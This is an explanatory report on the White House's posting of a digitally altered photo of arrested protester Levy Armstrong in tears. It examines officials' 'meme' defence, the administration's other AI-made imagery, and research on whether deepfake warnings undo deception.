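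The White House could answer most of these questions from its own records. The file its staff uploaded to X might contain information about the software that produced it, and copies saved from the site may have lost that information. Internal messages could show who supplied the file and who cleared it. If the image carries a SynthID mark, Google may be able to learn more from it than a public test would show. Gowal and colleagues explain that the watermark can hold a code, 136 bits long in SynthID-O, that distinguishes between different image generators or customers.

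### If Noem had not posted the original

The original photo settled within hours whether the White House's image had been altered, which SynthID has still not done. The original was available for comparison because Noem, a member of the same administration, had already posted it. EFF argued that without her post "we might not have known the reality of that arrest at all".

Without the original photograph, people would probably still have questioned the image. Kushner would still have said that his client did not cry, and her husband's video would still have appeared the next day. But the evidence of alteration would have been much weaker. The White House could have replied that the photograph showed a moment outside the video, and nobody could have overlaid the original to prove otherwise. Resemble.AI would have had only the captioned image to judge, and The New York Times could not have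 tried to recreate the edit. Dorr might also have answered differently if denial had been realistic.

The video could still have provided proof if it included the moment of the photograph. EFF concluded from this that the law must protect people's right to record officers at work, because independent recordings let the public contradict a false official account. Levy Armstrong had a lawyer beside her, and her husband was filming. Someone arrested alone, whose only photograph was the one the government chose to publish, would have to rely largely on their own word and on software that can be wrong.

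## The White House's defence that the image was a meme

The altered image had roughly 2.5 million views on X by the afternoon of 22 January, according to the Daily Herald's *White House shares doctored image portraying arrested church protester in tears*. The White House posted it without a label 33 minutes after Noem posted the real image, so many users could have seen the false version first, or never seen the real one.

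CBS News reported that Vice President Vance reposted the altered image, but it is not clear whether he knew it was false. In Minneapolis that day, he said the government would use "every resource" to imprison people who storm a church, according to NBC News' *White House shares an altered photo of arrested Minnesota protester*. Kaelan Dorr, the deputy communications director, also reshared the image when he answered its critics.

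Users of X soon attached a Community Note, a user-written correction that appears beneath a post once enough users rate it helpful, including people who usually disagree. Brodkin (2026), in *White House alters arrest photo of ICE protester*, quoted a note explaining that the photo had been altered to make Levy Armstrong "appear to be in distress" and that the head of Homeland Security had posted the unedited version. TheWrap quoted a shorter text, "Digitally altered image". PetaPixel's *The White House Publishes Manipulated Photo of Protester Being Arrested* (2026) described a note that also faulted the White House for leaving out a disclaimer. All three descriptions may be accurate, because users can propose several notes on one post and X can replace one with another as ratings come in.

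The note was in place by 23 January. People who saw the post before the note appeared, or saw a screenshot without it, got no warning.

The White House does not appear to have removed or corrected the post. Almost a month later, The Philadelphia Inquirer described the White House as "unrepentant". A genuine picture was available throughout, and the Department of Homeland Security used it in its press release about the arrest, Brodkin reported.

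### What officials said

Dorr replied to the critics on X that afternoon. He addressed his post, "yet again", to people who "reflexively defend perpetrators of heinous crimes", and wrote, "Enforcement of the law will continue. The memes will continue." He ended the post with "Thank you for your attention to this matter", a phrase Trump often uses to close his.

"Yet again" probably refers to March 2025, when Dorr defended a White House cartoon of another arrested woman in nearly the same words. "The arrests will continue. The memes will continue," he wrote, according to The Daily Beast's *How These White House Aides Twist Hit Memes Into MAGA Trolls*. He also accused the cartoon's critics of caring more about a meme than about fentanyl. The woman in the cartoon had a drug conviction, but Levy Armstrong had been under arrest for only a few hours and had not been tried, so the phrase "perpetrators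 of heinous crimes" assumed her guilt.

Abigail Jackson, a White House spokeswoman, mocked people for asking. "uM, eXCuSe mE??? iS tHAt DiGiTAlLy AlTeReD", she wrote, according to the Daily Herald. Internet users mix capital and lowercase letters like this to mimic someone mockingly. Her post implied the alteration was too obvious to need pointing out.

When several news organisations asked about the image, the press office sent them a link to Dorr's post. In *White House appears to admit it altered image of Minnesota protester’s arrest*, Marcus reported getting the link in reply to a question about whether the White House had used AI or other editing software.

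An unnamed senior White House official gave NBC News a more direct answer, confirming the alteration and calling the photo a "meme". NBC's report says that the White House "altered and posted" the image, which would make it less likely that an outside supplier made the edit. But "meme" is the only word it quotes from the official, so the rest may be the reporter's paraphrase. Daniel Dale, a fact-checker at CNN, also wrote that the White House had "confirmed" posting a fake image. His evidence may have been weaker, since he told Common Dreams that the White House had directed him to Dorr's post.

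A spokesperson told NOTUS by email that the account "often posts memes to effectively communicate our message". In the same email, the spokesperson said that pictures of immigration detainees that Trump had shown reporters that week "were not digitally altered". The White House was therefore asking the public to treat some of its pictures of arrested people as memes and others as evidence, without labelling which were which.

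Trump does not appear to have commented on the altered image. The memes continued, as Dorr had promised. On 30 October 2026 the White House account posted an AI-generated image of a pumpkin carved with a racist stereotype to attack Democrats, according to Comic Sands' *White House Ripped After Posting Halloween Photo Of Racist Stereotype* (2026).

### Was anyone deceived?

Officials never set out their defence in full, but it seems to be that the altered image deceived nobody because it was a meme and people understand memes as jokes.

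The argument depends on what "meme" means. The word can cover any picture or phrase that people copy, adapt and pass around online. The altered image fits that description, but so would a widely shared forged letter, so fitting it does not make the image a joke. More often, people use "meme" for a joke in a format they recognise. Viewers who know the format understand such memes as jokes, but the White House has to show that the altered image was a meme in this sense.

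Some viewers can miss even a real joke. Huamani (2026) writes in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* that memes have always been "indecipherable to outsiders". Outsiders will probably be puzzled by a strange cartoon, but they have no reason to be puzzled by a realistic photograph of an arrest, because it looks like news.

David Rand, a professor of information science at Cornell University, told Huamani that calling the image a meme seems to be "an attempt to cast it as a joke or humorous post", like the administration's earlier cartoons. He said this was presumably meant to shield officials from criticism for posting manipulated media. He found the purpose of the arrest image "much more ambiguous" than that of the cartoons.

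The post's text supports Rand's doubts. With the original photo, the caption would have been an ordinary, if hostile, announcement of an arrest. The tears are the only possible joke, and viewers could not know they were invented.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert, compared the image with an earlier video posted by Trump, in which the president dumps faeces on protesters from a fighter jet. Farid told the Daily Herald that the video was "tasteless and disturbing" but "not designed to be deceptive". He put the arrest image "on the deceptive side" because it was manipulated and unlabelled, and said such pictures could easily convince viewers that they were real.

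Trump had posted realistic fakes before, including a video of the FBI supposedly arresting Barack Obama. Anyone could tell that video was fake, because the arrest of a former president would have dominated the news. But Levy Armstrong's arrest was real and in the news, so a viewer who checked whether it had happened would have found that it had, and might well have trusted the tears too. Don Moynihan, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, called this kind of subtle change to a plausible image "a new level of manipulative propaganda".

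### The case for the White House

Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who founded an influencer marketing firm, gave Huamani the best defence of the post. He said that people who are "terminally online" would "instantly recognize it as a meme". Their grandparents might not, but because the image looks real, they would ask their children or grandchildren about it. He thought it would be even better if the image provoked a fierce reaction, because that would help it spread.

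Some evidence suggests that regular followers would recognise the style. Common Dreams, a progressive outlet that criticised the post, called AI-made pictures of weeping targets "a house style of sorts" for the White House account. Its examples were the March 2025 cartoon and a July 2025 altered photograph of the Democratic congressman Jimmy Gomez. CBS News reported that many users who commented on the arrest image said it looked manipulated, and TheWrap found some who mocked it as "bad AI".

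The White House could also point out that Noem had already published the original photo. An administration trying to hide how Levy Armstrong had really looked would have been unlikely to do that.

Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame told AFP that edited images like this one are now "commonplace in partisan politics" and could be considered the modern version of newspaper political cartoons. The comparison helps the White House, but it is imperfect because newspaper readers can see that a cartoon is a drawing. Scheirer also saw "a notable lack of decorum" when such images came through official channels.

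The image may still have deceived some people, since commenters are a poor sample of its audience. Some had probably seen Noem's photo, while people who believed the White House's version had little reason to comment on whether it was real. Commenters who noticed the edit also didn't necessarily take it as a joke. One user quoted by AFP objected to anyone manipulating photographs and "presenting them as fact".

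Henry concedes that some viewers would think the picture was real. He expects the confused ones to ask a relative, but people usually ask only when something seems odd, and a photograph of a woman crying as she is arrested does not. Henry explains well why the post worked as publicity, but his explanation is a poor argument that everyone understood the image as a joke.

Noem's post is better evidence for the White House, since it makes a coordinated plan to conceal the truth unlikely. But the two offices may not have coordinated, and her post didn't help people who saw only the altered image.

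Some of the intended audience may have enjoyed the outrage more than any joke. In NPR's *What's behind the Trump administration's immigration memes?* (2025), Ryan Milner, who studies internet culture at the College of Charleston, said the administration's earlier immigration memes appeal to people who enjoy "owning the libs", and that making opponents "freak out and cry foul" is part of the point. EFF rejected that reading of the arrest image, writing that it "isn't about 'owning the libs'" and that the White House was using technology to lie. Both descriptions could be right, because a post can please supporters by angering their opponents and still mislead other people.

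Nobody appears to have surveyed the people who saw the image, so the number who believed it is unknown. Some very likely did, because the image was realistic and many people saw it.

Calling the image a meme also does not address the complaint that it insulted Levy Armstrong, which does not depend on anyone being deceived. A viewer who knew the tears were fake would still have seen a government picture made to humiliate her. Her lawyer, Jordan Kushner, told CBS News that it was "a huge insult" to show her behaving in a way she had not.

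### The cartoon of March 2025

The cartoon that Dorr had defended in March 2025 also shows a woman crying during an arrest. ICE had arrested Virginia Basora-Gonzalez, a citizen of the Dominican Republic, in Philadelphia that month for allegedly re-entering the United States illegally after being deported. The White House posted a photograph of her in handcuffs and, in a caption quoted by Comic Sands, called her a convicted fentanyl trafficker and added, "She wept when taken into custody."

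On 27 March the account quoted a post about the arrest that included real photographs, and added an AI-generated picture of an ICE officer handcuffing her as she cries. The picture imitates the hand-drawn style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that made *Spirited Away*. Two days earlier OpenAI had released a new image generator for ChatGPT, and users were turning photographs into Ghibli-style scenes. The post drew more than 51 million views in a day, according to Know Your Meme's *The White House's Studio Ghibli AI Deportation Tweet* (2025).

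Many people found the drawing cruel. Alex Pfeiffer, the principal deputy communications director, answered that it was "a drawing depicting a convicted fentanyl dealer being arrested by ICE". He said some people were more upset about it than about "the poisoning of Americans".

Suppose someone who had never heard of either woman saw both pictures.

| | Cartoon of Basora-Gonzalez | Altered image of Levy Armstrong |
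|---|---|---|
| What it appears to be | A drawing | A news photograph |
| Would the viewer believe she was arrested? | Probably, because of the quoted post. It is true. | Yes. It is true. |
| Would the viewer believe she cried? | Perhaps. It is true, by the White House's account. | Yes. It is false. |
| What could correct a mistake? | The real photographs in the quoted post | Noem's post and, later, the Community Note |

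The cartoon is obviously artificial, but its main claim, that the woman was crying, appears to be accurate. Comic Sands, which criticised the post, also said she was in tears. A viewer might be misled about details such as the officer's appearance, but would know that an artist or a computer had drawn them. The objection to the cartoon is therefore mainly that the government was mocking someone's distress.

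The altered image would give viewers a false belief about what Levy Armstrong did, and nothing in the picture would give them reason to doubt it. Dorr could not say the image was only a drawing, as Pfeiffer truthfully could about the cartoon. Calling it a "meme" is not an equivalent defence, because people cannot tell from the word whether a picture is real.

The comparison also weakens the claim that regular followers would have understood that the image was a meme. Some may have remembered the cartoon and assumed the tears were another joke. But the White House had said that Basora-Gonzalez really wept, and had posted real photographs of her arrest. Followers who remembered that had some reason to think Levy Armstrong's tears were real too.

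## The administration's other AI imagery since January 2025

The cartoon of March 2025 and the altered image both came from the official White House account, but most of the administration's AI imagery has come from Trump's personal account on Truth Social, a social network he owns. Maher explains in *‘Clever and a little bit offensive’* that each administration inherits the White House accounts and their followers from the last one, and that the old posts are archived. Trump's account belongs to him, although he also uses it to announce major policies and personnel changes.

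Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted the posts that used AI on Trump's account and the White House's X account between Trump's inauguration and 23 October 2025. Trump's account had 36 and the White House's had at least 14. Of Trump's posts, 21 promoted him or his administration, 12 degraded his opponents and three supported a policy message. Tuquero did not explain how PolitiFact decided that a picture was AI-made.

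The Financial Times later counted at least 75 AI posts on Trump's account since the start of 2026, in an article that The Irish Times (2026) republished in May. Of these, 57 were from the first three weeks of May and eight from April, which leaves ten for the first three months of the year. The newspaper called its method conservative and thought it had probably missed some. Trump had posted more than 2,700 times in that period, so the AI posts it identified made up just under 3 per cent of his posts.

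Both counts include obvious fantasies as well as fakes that could fool people, so they are a poor guide to how often the accounts misled anyone.

### Trump's account in 2025

On 25 February 2025 Trump's account posted a video of the Gaza Strip rebuilt as a luxury resort, with a golden statue of him, bearded belly dancers and Elon Musk under a shower of banknotes. Schenk (2025), in *AI 'Trump Gaza' Video Published On Donald Trump's Official Social Media*, also found it on his Instagram account. Trump gave no explanation, and on his account the video came close to advertising his plan for Gaza. Its makers, Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, said they had meant it as a satire of that plan, according to Fortune (2025). They had made it in eight hours to try out a new AI tool. Vromen had put it online only briefly, and they did not know how it had reached the president.

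On Friday 2 May, days before cardinals met to choose a successor to Pope Francis, the account posted a picture of Trump in a white cassock and mitre. MPR News (2025) reported that the White House's X account reposted it shortly afterwards. Cardinal Timothy Dolan of New York, who is friendly with Trump, said "it wasn't good". Trump said somebody else had made the picture "in fun". When a reporter pointed out that the official White House account had used it, he answered, "Give me a break."

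On 20 July, Trump's account posted an 86-second video showing a fake arrest of Barack Obama. It opens with genuine clips of Obama and other Democrats saying that nobody is above the law, then cuts to AI footage of FBI agents handcuffing Obama in the Oval Office in front of Trump, and of Obama behind bars in an orange jumpsuit. Trump was publicly accusing Obama of treason at the time. NDTV's *Donald Trump Posts AI Video Of Barack Obama's Arrest* reported that the post had no disclaimer. According to the German broadcaster DW, however, the footage carried the watermark of the pro-Trump TikTok account that made it, which had about 8,000 followers. About an hour later, Trump's account posted another video, of men in suits standing in handcuffs in front of the Capitol.

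Trump's most deceptive post of 2025 was probably a video, shared on 27 September, that looked like a Fox News report and showed him promising every American a "medbed card". Medbeds are imaginary beds that cure all diseases, an idea from online conspiracy theories. Liptak and O'Sullivan, in *Trump shares apparent AI video promoting 'medbed' conspiracy theory*, reported that the segment had never aired. PetaPixel's *President Trump Deletes AI-Generated News Report About 'Medbeds'* (2025) noted that the video was realistic, that Trump had not marked it as AI and that the post disappeared within hours. Asked what Trump had meant, the press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that he "likes to share memes" and to repost things he sees. Presidents announce health programmes on television, so a viewer who had never heard of medbeds could have believed the video.

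Two days later, shortly before a government shutdown, the account posted a video of the Democratic leaders in Congress set to mariachi music. Hakeem Jeffries wears a sombrero and a handlebar moustache, and a fabricated Chuck Schumer says, "Nobody likes Democrats." The video promoted a false Republican claim that Democrats were shutting down the government to give free healthcare to immigrants in the country illegally. Users reshared it 19,400 times, more than any other AI post Tuquero counted on Trump's account. White House accounts also used it.

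The video of Trump dumping faeces on protesters from a jet appeared on 18 October, the day of the "No Kings" demonstrations against him. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said Trump was "using satire to make a point". That defence works better for this video than for the medbed video, because nobody could have mistaken this one for news.

### Trump's account in 2026

In February 2026 the account posted a video repeating claims of fraud in the 2020 election. It ended with a racist clip showing Barack and Michelle Obama as apes. Trump deleted the post but refused to apologise, saying he "didn't make a mistake" and "didn't see the whole thing".

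An April image of Trump as a Jesus-like figure angered some of his own supporters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Michael Knowles, a conservative Catholic podcaster, urged Trump to delete it, and that the podcaster Riley Gaines wrote that "God shall not be mocked". Trump said the picture was meant to show him as a doctor.

Three posts from later in the year were more like the White House's picture of Levy Armstrong because they passed as photographs of real places or events.

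In early July, Trump shared a picture of the Obamas waving before boarding an Air Force One covered in graffiti. *Trump Faces Scrutiny For Sharing Fake Photo Of The Obamas* (Michelle, 2026) identified it as digitally altered. The graffiti probably made many viewers suspicious.

On 24 September, Trump's account posted a more believable picture, which shows him with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at Xi's arrival at Joint Base Andrews, near Washington. Both men's wives were there, but neither appears in the picture. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump posts AI generated image showing altered Xi Jinping arrival scene* reported that someone seemed to have removed them digitally, and identified the only woman left as Natalie Harp, one of Trump's aides. Comic Sands' *Trump Shares Photo With Crowley's Face Edited To Be Harp* (2026) identified her instead as Monica Crowley, the US chief of protocol,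 with her face edited to resemble Harp's. Crowley attended the ceremony and posted her own photographs of it. Comparing the woman's clothes and position with those photographs should settle who she was.

By 15 October Trump had also posted "before" and "after" photographs of a restored White House column. Reddit users noticed that the steps on either side of the restored column did not match. Google's detector flagged the picture as "made or edited with OpenAI", according to gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026).

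### What the official accounts posted

The official accounts often followed Trump's lead. In February 2025 he likened himself to a king on Truth Social, and less than an hour later the White House's X account posted an AI picture of him as a king, in the style of a *Time* magazine cover. An Associated Press article republished by PBS called such portraits "not deceptive but self-evident in their fictitiousness".

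The White House also used pictures of people crying. Its X account posted an AI parody of Senator Elizabeth Warren in tears, dressed as Eva Perón in the film *Evita*, after she criticised Trump's financial support for Argentina's president. The Washington Post's *‘It’s a war’* (2025) reports that the White House's most-watched TikTok video, with more than 45 million views, included a photo of a crying arrestee and the caption "Ahhh that deportation feeling". The video has since disappeared, and the White House would not say why. The video's success may help explain why someone added tears to the picture of Levy Armstrong, though no direct evidence connects the two.

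In early January 2026, before Levy Armstrong's arrest, the official White House account posted a Pixar-style AI meme about Somalis after claims of fraud at daycare centres in Minnesota, according to a news report cited in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026).

A more serious case concerns Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom the government deported to El Salvador in March 2025 despite an order not to send him there. The government maintained that he belonged to the MS-13 gang, which his family and lawyers denied. On 18 April, Trump's account posted a picture of Trump holding a photograph of a tattooed hand, and the White House's X account repeated the claim that Abrego Garcia was in the gang the next day. The fingers have tattoos of a marijuana leaf, a smiley face, a cross and a skull, and the characters M, S, 1 and 3 appear above them in a printed font.

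Jacobson (2025), in *Donald Trump’s altered Abrego Garcia photo*, found that those characters do not appear in other photographs of Abrego Garcia's hand. Gang experts also told him that they did not recognise the four symbols as signs of MS-13.

Fstoppers' *Did Trump Photoshop Gang Tattoos Onto A Photo?* argued that the characters were notes explaining what the symbols supposedly stood for, and that whoever added them had not necessarily meant to deceive. The layout supports this, because small printed words under the tattoos name each symbol. But Trump used the added text as evidence against Abrego Garcia, whom his government had deported. He wrote that Abrego Garcia had "MS-13 tattooed onto his knuckles". When an ABC News interviewer told him that the lettering was Photoshopped, he insisted that it was "not 'interpreted'", according to PolitiFact.

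The White House published another realistic fake a month after the altered image. On 22 February 2026, after the US men's hockey team won Olympic gold, its TikTok account posted a video in which the player Brady Tkachuk appears to insult Canadians with an expletive. Briceño (2026), in *TikTok shared by White House of U.S. Olympian Brady Tkachuk is AI-generated*, traced the clip to a news conference a year earlier, where he had not said this. Fortune (2026) reported that Tkachuk said it was "not my voice and not my lips moving". The video had a label saying it "contains AI-generated media", which TikTok may have added automatically. But the video combined several clips, most of them apparently real, and viewers could not tell which one the label referred to.

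### Where the altered image falls

These posts differ in whether they are photorealistic, meaning that they look like unedited photographs or recordings, and in whether they present something false about a real person as fact.

| Date | What it showed | Account | Photorealistic? | False factual claim about a real person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Gaza as a resort | Trump | Partly | No, an imagined future |
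| April 2025 | "MS-13" on Abrego Garcia's hand | Trump and White House | A real photo with printed text | Yes |
| May 2025 | Trump as pope | Trump and White House | Yes | No |
| July 2025 | Obama's arrest | Trump | Yes | Yes, but easy to disprove |
| September 2025 | Medbed report | Trump | Yes | Yes, about Trump himself |
| September 2025 | Schumer and Jeffries | Trump and White House | Partly | Invented speech, presented as parody |
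| October 2025 | Jet over protesters | Trump | Partly | No |
| January 2026 | Levy Armstrong crying | White House | Yes | Yes |
| February 2026 | The Obamas as apes | Trump | No | No, a racist insult |
| February 2026 | Tkachuk insulting Canadians | White House | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 | The Obamas and a graffiti-covered plane | Trump | Yes | Perhaps |
| September 2026 | Xi's arrival | Trump | Yes | Yes |

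Some of these answers are judgement calls, because a video can look real and still be absurd, and people disagree about how absurd it must be before nobody believes it. The table also does not measure cruelty. The ape video was among the most offensive of these posts, although it could not have given anyone a false belief about what the Obamas had done.

The answer to both questions is clearly yes for the altered image of Levy Armstrong, the Tkachuk video and the picture of Xi's arrival. The altered image did more damage to the person in it than the other two. Levy Armstrong was in federal custody when the White House published it, while Tkachuk was a famous athlete who could call a press conference and had not been accused of a crime.

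### Was it the first of its kind?

As the digital forensics expert Hany Farid pointed out to CBS News, the Armstrong image was "not the first time" the White House had shared AI-manipulated or AI-generated content. The White House had also already used an altered photograph against a person in government custody, when it published the picture of Abrego Garcia's hand. In that case, though, the editor added typed text, and there is no sign that this required AI.

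The closest precedent may be the July 2025 picture of Jimmy Gomez in tears, which Common Dreams had noted. If that picture could pass for unedited, the White House had already convincingly faked a real person's tears six months before it did so to Levy Armstrong. But Gomez was a politician in a public argument with the administration, not a defendant.

A disputed Homeland Security post could be an even more serious precedent. On 17 October 2025, the department's X account shared a TikTok video of young Black men with on-screen text about a $50,000 cartel bounty on ICE agents, and added, "We'll see you cowards soon." Latin Times reported that users traced the clip to TikTok and said someone had changed it from its original context. The Independent also questioned whether the text was original. The Post Millennial, a conservative outlet, quoted a reply insisting that one of the men had posted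 the threat himself and then deleted it, but also reported that the man said his account had been hacked. The available reports do not establish whether the text was genuine, but if it was false, the department attributed a threat of violence to real people who had not made it.

The altered image seems to be the first known case of an official US government account using a realistic, unlabelled edit to change how a criminal defendant appeared to behave during her arrest. AFP's *Trump deepfakes glorify himself, trash rivals* (2025) had already called Trump's administration the first to make hyper-realistic fakes a core communications strategy, but its leading examples were fantasies of Trump as a king, a fighter pilot and Superman. An earlier case could turn up, because Tuquero's count of official posts was a minimum and covered only the White House's X account.

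### The people behind the posts

The White House declined to tell Maher in August 2025 who ran its social media accounts. The Daily Beast had reported that spring that the memes came from a small team that included Alex Pfeiffer, the principal deputy communications director; Kaelan Dorr, a deputy communications director; and Billy McLaughlin, the director of digital content. The White House (2025) had announced Pfeiffer's and Dorr's appointments that January. Pfeiffer had been a producer for Tucker Carlson at Fox News, and Dorr had worked in Trump's first administration.

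McLaughlin seems to have left in August 2025 and Pfeiffer a few weeks later, according to the newsletter Garbage Day, so Dorr was probably the only one of the three still there when the White House published the altered image. The Washington Post's *Inside the Trump White House's relentless strategy to dominate news* (2025) describes him as the head of the digital team, which makes him one of the people most likely to know who edited the photograph.

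Officials have described the memes as a serious tool. Dorr told The Hill that he asks "what's the purpose" of each post and that the team tries not to latch on to trends. But another White House official praised the team to Maher for "hijacking trends". McLaughlin wrote on leaving that the work "was not entertainment for entertainment's sake", The Daily Beast reported. Staff could choose posts for their political effect and still be joking, but these remarks make it harder to dismiss the altered image as just a joke.

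A New York Times article reproduced in the AI Incident Database reported that in most cases it was unclear whether Trump or a member of his team had posted the AI imagery on his own account. Harp brings him printed drafts of messages, some taken from other people's accounts, The Irish Times reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

Much of the material comes from strangers. Michigan Public's *Trump's Truth Social lays bare narrow obsessions of an extremely online president* (2026) found that just under a quarter of Trump's posts in the first four months of 2026 were reshares from other social media. Amateurs had made many of the videos and memes available to him, and AI had generated others. The Gaza and Obama videos both came to his account from strangers. There is no sign that the White House got the altered image from a stranger's account.

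### Homeland Security's videos and tools

The Department of Homeland Security, which published the original photo, has a large publicity operation. ICE alone employs several dozen public affairs officers, producers and strategists. The Washington Post reviewed thousands of their internal messages and found that the White House regularly pressed them for more videos of arrests.

On 10 June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles, an ICE official passed on a White House request to "flood" social and traditional media with pictures of arrests. ICE's X account, which had posted three times earlier that day, then posted 38 times in 11 hours. In May 2025, also at the White House's request, an ICE manager asked whether staff could re-edit a video of a deportation flight to show fewer women. An official replied that a producer would cut them out.

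Department spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin said the White House had given the department's communications staff "autonomy". They may well have had it day to day, but the messages show that the White House sometimes asked for particular pictures and edits. Those requests make it more plausible that the two offices also exchanged photographs of Levy Armstrong's arrest, although no published message shows that they did.

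An earlier Washington Post investigation found at least six Homeland Security videos that used real footage but misrepresented where or when it was filmed, according to Mediaite's *Trump White House Defends Misleading DHS Propaganda Because They Are ‘Banger Memes’*. In at least one case, the footage had been digitally altered. The White House defended the videos as "banger memes", a phrase its X account had used in July 2025 when it wrote that nothing in the Constitution forbids posting them.

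The department's social media accounts have also posted recruitment advertisements for immigration agents, Bible verses and messages celebrating "Christmas after mass deportations". Some of the videos looked AI-generated, but outsiders did not know what tools the department had until it published its annual inventory of AI uses on 28 January 2026, six days after the White House posted the altered image. A White House budget office memorandum requires such inventories from federal agencies. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reported that law enforcement was the most common use.

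The inventory also has an entry for editing images, videos and other public affairs material. Government Technology's *DHS Using Google and Adobe AI to Make Videos*, reprinted from MIT Technology Review, describes the products it lists:

- **Veo 3**, Google's video generator, which the department uses through a filmmaking program called Flow. A user can generate short clips with dialogue and background noise, then assemble them into a finished film.
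- **Adobe Firefly**, which generates images, video, soundtracks and speech.

The department estimated it had between 100 and 1,000 licences for these tools. The article called this the first concrete evidence that Homeland Security used such generators to make content for the public, but said nobody could trace a particular post to a particular tool. Adobe can mark a video as AI-made, for example, but the mark does not always survive when someone uploads the file to another site.

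The inventory is weak evidence about the altered image because it covers Homeland Security, not the White House. It does show that an agency working closely with the White House had professional AI tools, so a White House employee who wanted an edited picture would not have needed a consumer chatbot.

### Opponents, the public and the midterms

AFP reported in January 2026 that some of Trump's political rivals had adopted similar AI-driven messaging. The best-known imitator is Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, whose press office began mocking Trump's style on X in August 2025 with capital letters, nicknames and parody memes of people such as JD Vance. Newsom's office told Maher that its account had gained more than 250,000 followers that month. The parodies depended on readers recognising the imitation, so they were more like the White House's cartoons than its picture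 of Levy Armstrong.

Trump has also been the target of realistic fakes. In September 2026, two fabricated pictures of him kissing an aide on a golf course spread on social media, and the White House publicly responded to them, according to Raw Story's *Trump White House scrambles after ‘kissing’ photo with devoted aide goes viral* (2026).

After Renee Good's death in January, members of the public posted many fabricated videos on social media. Some showed women driving away from ICE officers who had told them to stop, which resembled the disputed circumstances of Good's death. Others showed people shouting at officers or throwing food in their faces. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos online, told Huamani that most probably came from accounts trying to attract clicks. He thought some opponents of ICE watched them as "fan fiction", hoping to see officers meet resistance. Like the altered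 image, these videos could mislead people about events in Minneapolis, but they lacked the authority of a government account.

By the autumn, AI imagery was common in campaign advertising. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (Nieman Lab, November 2026) put spending on such advertisements in the midterm elections at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. Republican-affiliated groups were behind about nine in ten of the advertisements. The uses ranged from substitutes for stock footage to deepfakes of candidates, so the total does not measure deception. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (Fortune, October 2026) reported that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70 per cent of them did not disclose it.

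## The harms experts warned of, and the evidence for them

Critics of the altered image warned of five harms. Viewers might go on believing the false picture after a correction, people might stop trusting what the government publishes, and genuine evidence might become easier to deny. They also said the image humiliated a Black woman in a way that recalled racist caricature, and that it might frighten other people out of protesting. Nobody appears to have run an experiment or a poll on the image itself, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other fakes.

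### Whether a correction undoes the deception

Michael Spikes, who researches news literacy at Northwestern University, told Huamani that an altered image from a credible source "crystallizes an idea of what's happening" rather than showing what is really happening. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, thought most viewers can't tell whether a video is fake. He expected them to notice even a gibberish street sign only in the "best-case scenario".

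The altered image had no such flaw, and its Community Note came too late for some viewers. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether people still rely on a fake when they know it is one. In two of their three experiments, Americans watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official admitting in a bar to taking a bribe, seemingly unaware of the camera. One version was genuine footage of an actor, and the other was a deepfake that replaced his face with another actor's.

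Some viewers first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, some read a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake, and some read nothing. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Viewers then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake, from −3 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The second experiment, with 275 people, produced these averages:

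| Warning | Fake video: is he guilty? | Fake video: is it a deepfake? | Genuine video: is he guilty? | Genuine video: is it a deepfake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 0.27 | 2.18 | 0.33 |
| General | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.49 | −0.18 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.97 |

Without a warning, viewers rated the fake and the genuine video almost identically on both questions, which fits Carrasco's view. The control group's average guilt rating was −0.29. Unwarned viewers of the fake averaged 2.43 points above the control group, and viewers who read the specific warning averaged 0.91 points above it, so the warning removed a little over 60 per cent of the fake's effect on guilt ratings.

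Some viewers may have disbelieved the warning, but others accepted it and were still influenced by the video. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the specific warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, yet 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it. In the third experiment, British participants watched a fake video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, and 15 of the 30 who accepted that it was a deepfake still relied on it.

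About half the participants relied on the fake despite the warning (53, 47 and 56 per cent in the three experiments), although Clark and Lewandowsky write "most participants". They also acknowledge a weakness in the design. Carter existed only in the experiment, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story and answered that he was guilty within it, as people do with films they know are fiction.

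Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in Britain a written briefing about a fictional hit-and-run. Most of them then watched a deepfake in which a witness names a local politician as the driver. People who watched it thought the politician guiltier than people who had only read the briefing did. A warning greatly reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. However, the warning said the content was "likely to be false", which leaves some chance that it was true, so a viewer who became slightly more suspicious of the politician was not necessarily making a mistake.

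Fakes can also damage the reputations of people viewers already know. PsyPost described an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands with doctored videos of the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma. Viewers found the videos far less believable than genuine footage, but their opinions of both politicians still fell.

These experiments differ from the White House's post in two important ways. Participants read the warning before they saw the fake, whereas many people saw the altered image with no note or learned only later that it was altered. A video confession is also direct evidence of guilt, unlike a picture of someone crying. Someone who missed or forgot the correction would wrongly believe that Levy Armstrong had cried, and might think her weak or remorseful, but the image would not have misled them about what she did in the church.

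### The sceptics

In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), Ching, Twomey and colleagues argue that "speculation and scare mongering" about deepfakes has far outpaced the research. They searched five databases in April 2024, found 2,004 papers and judged only 22 relevant. Those studies were inconclusive on whether deepfakes persuade people better than other kinds of misinformation. Many could not answer the question because the researchers never compared a deepfake with the same false claim in writing.

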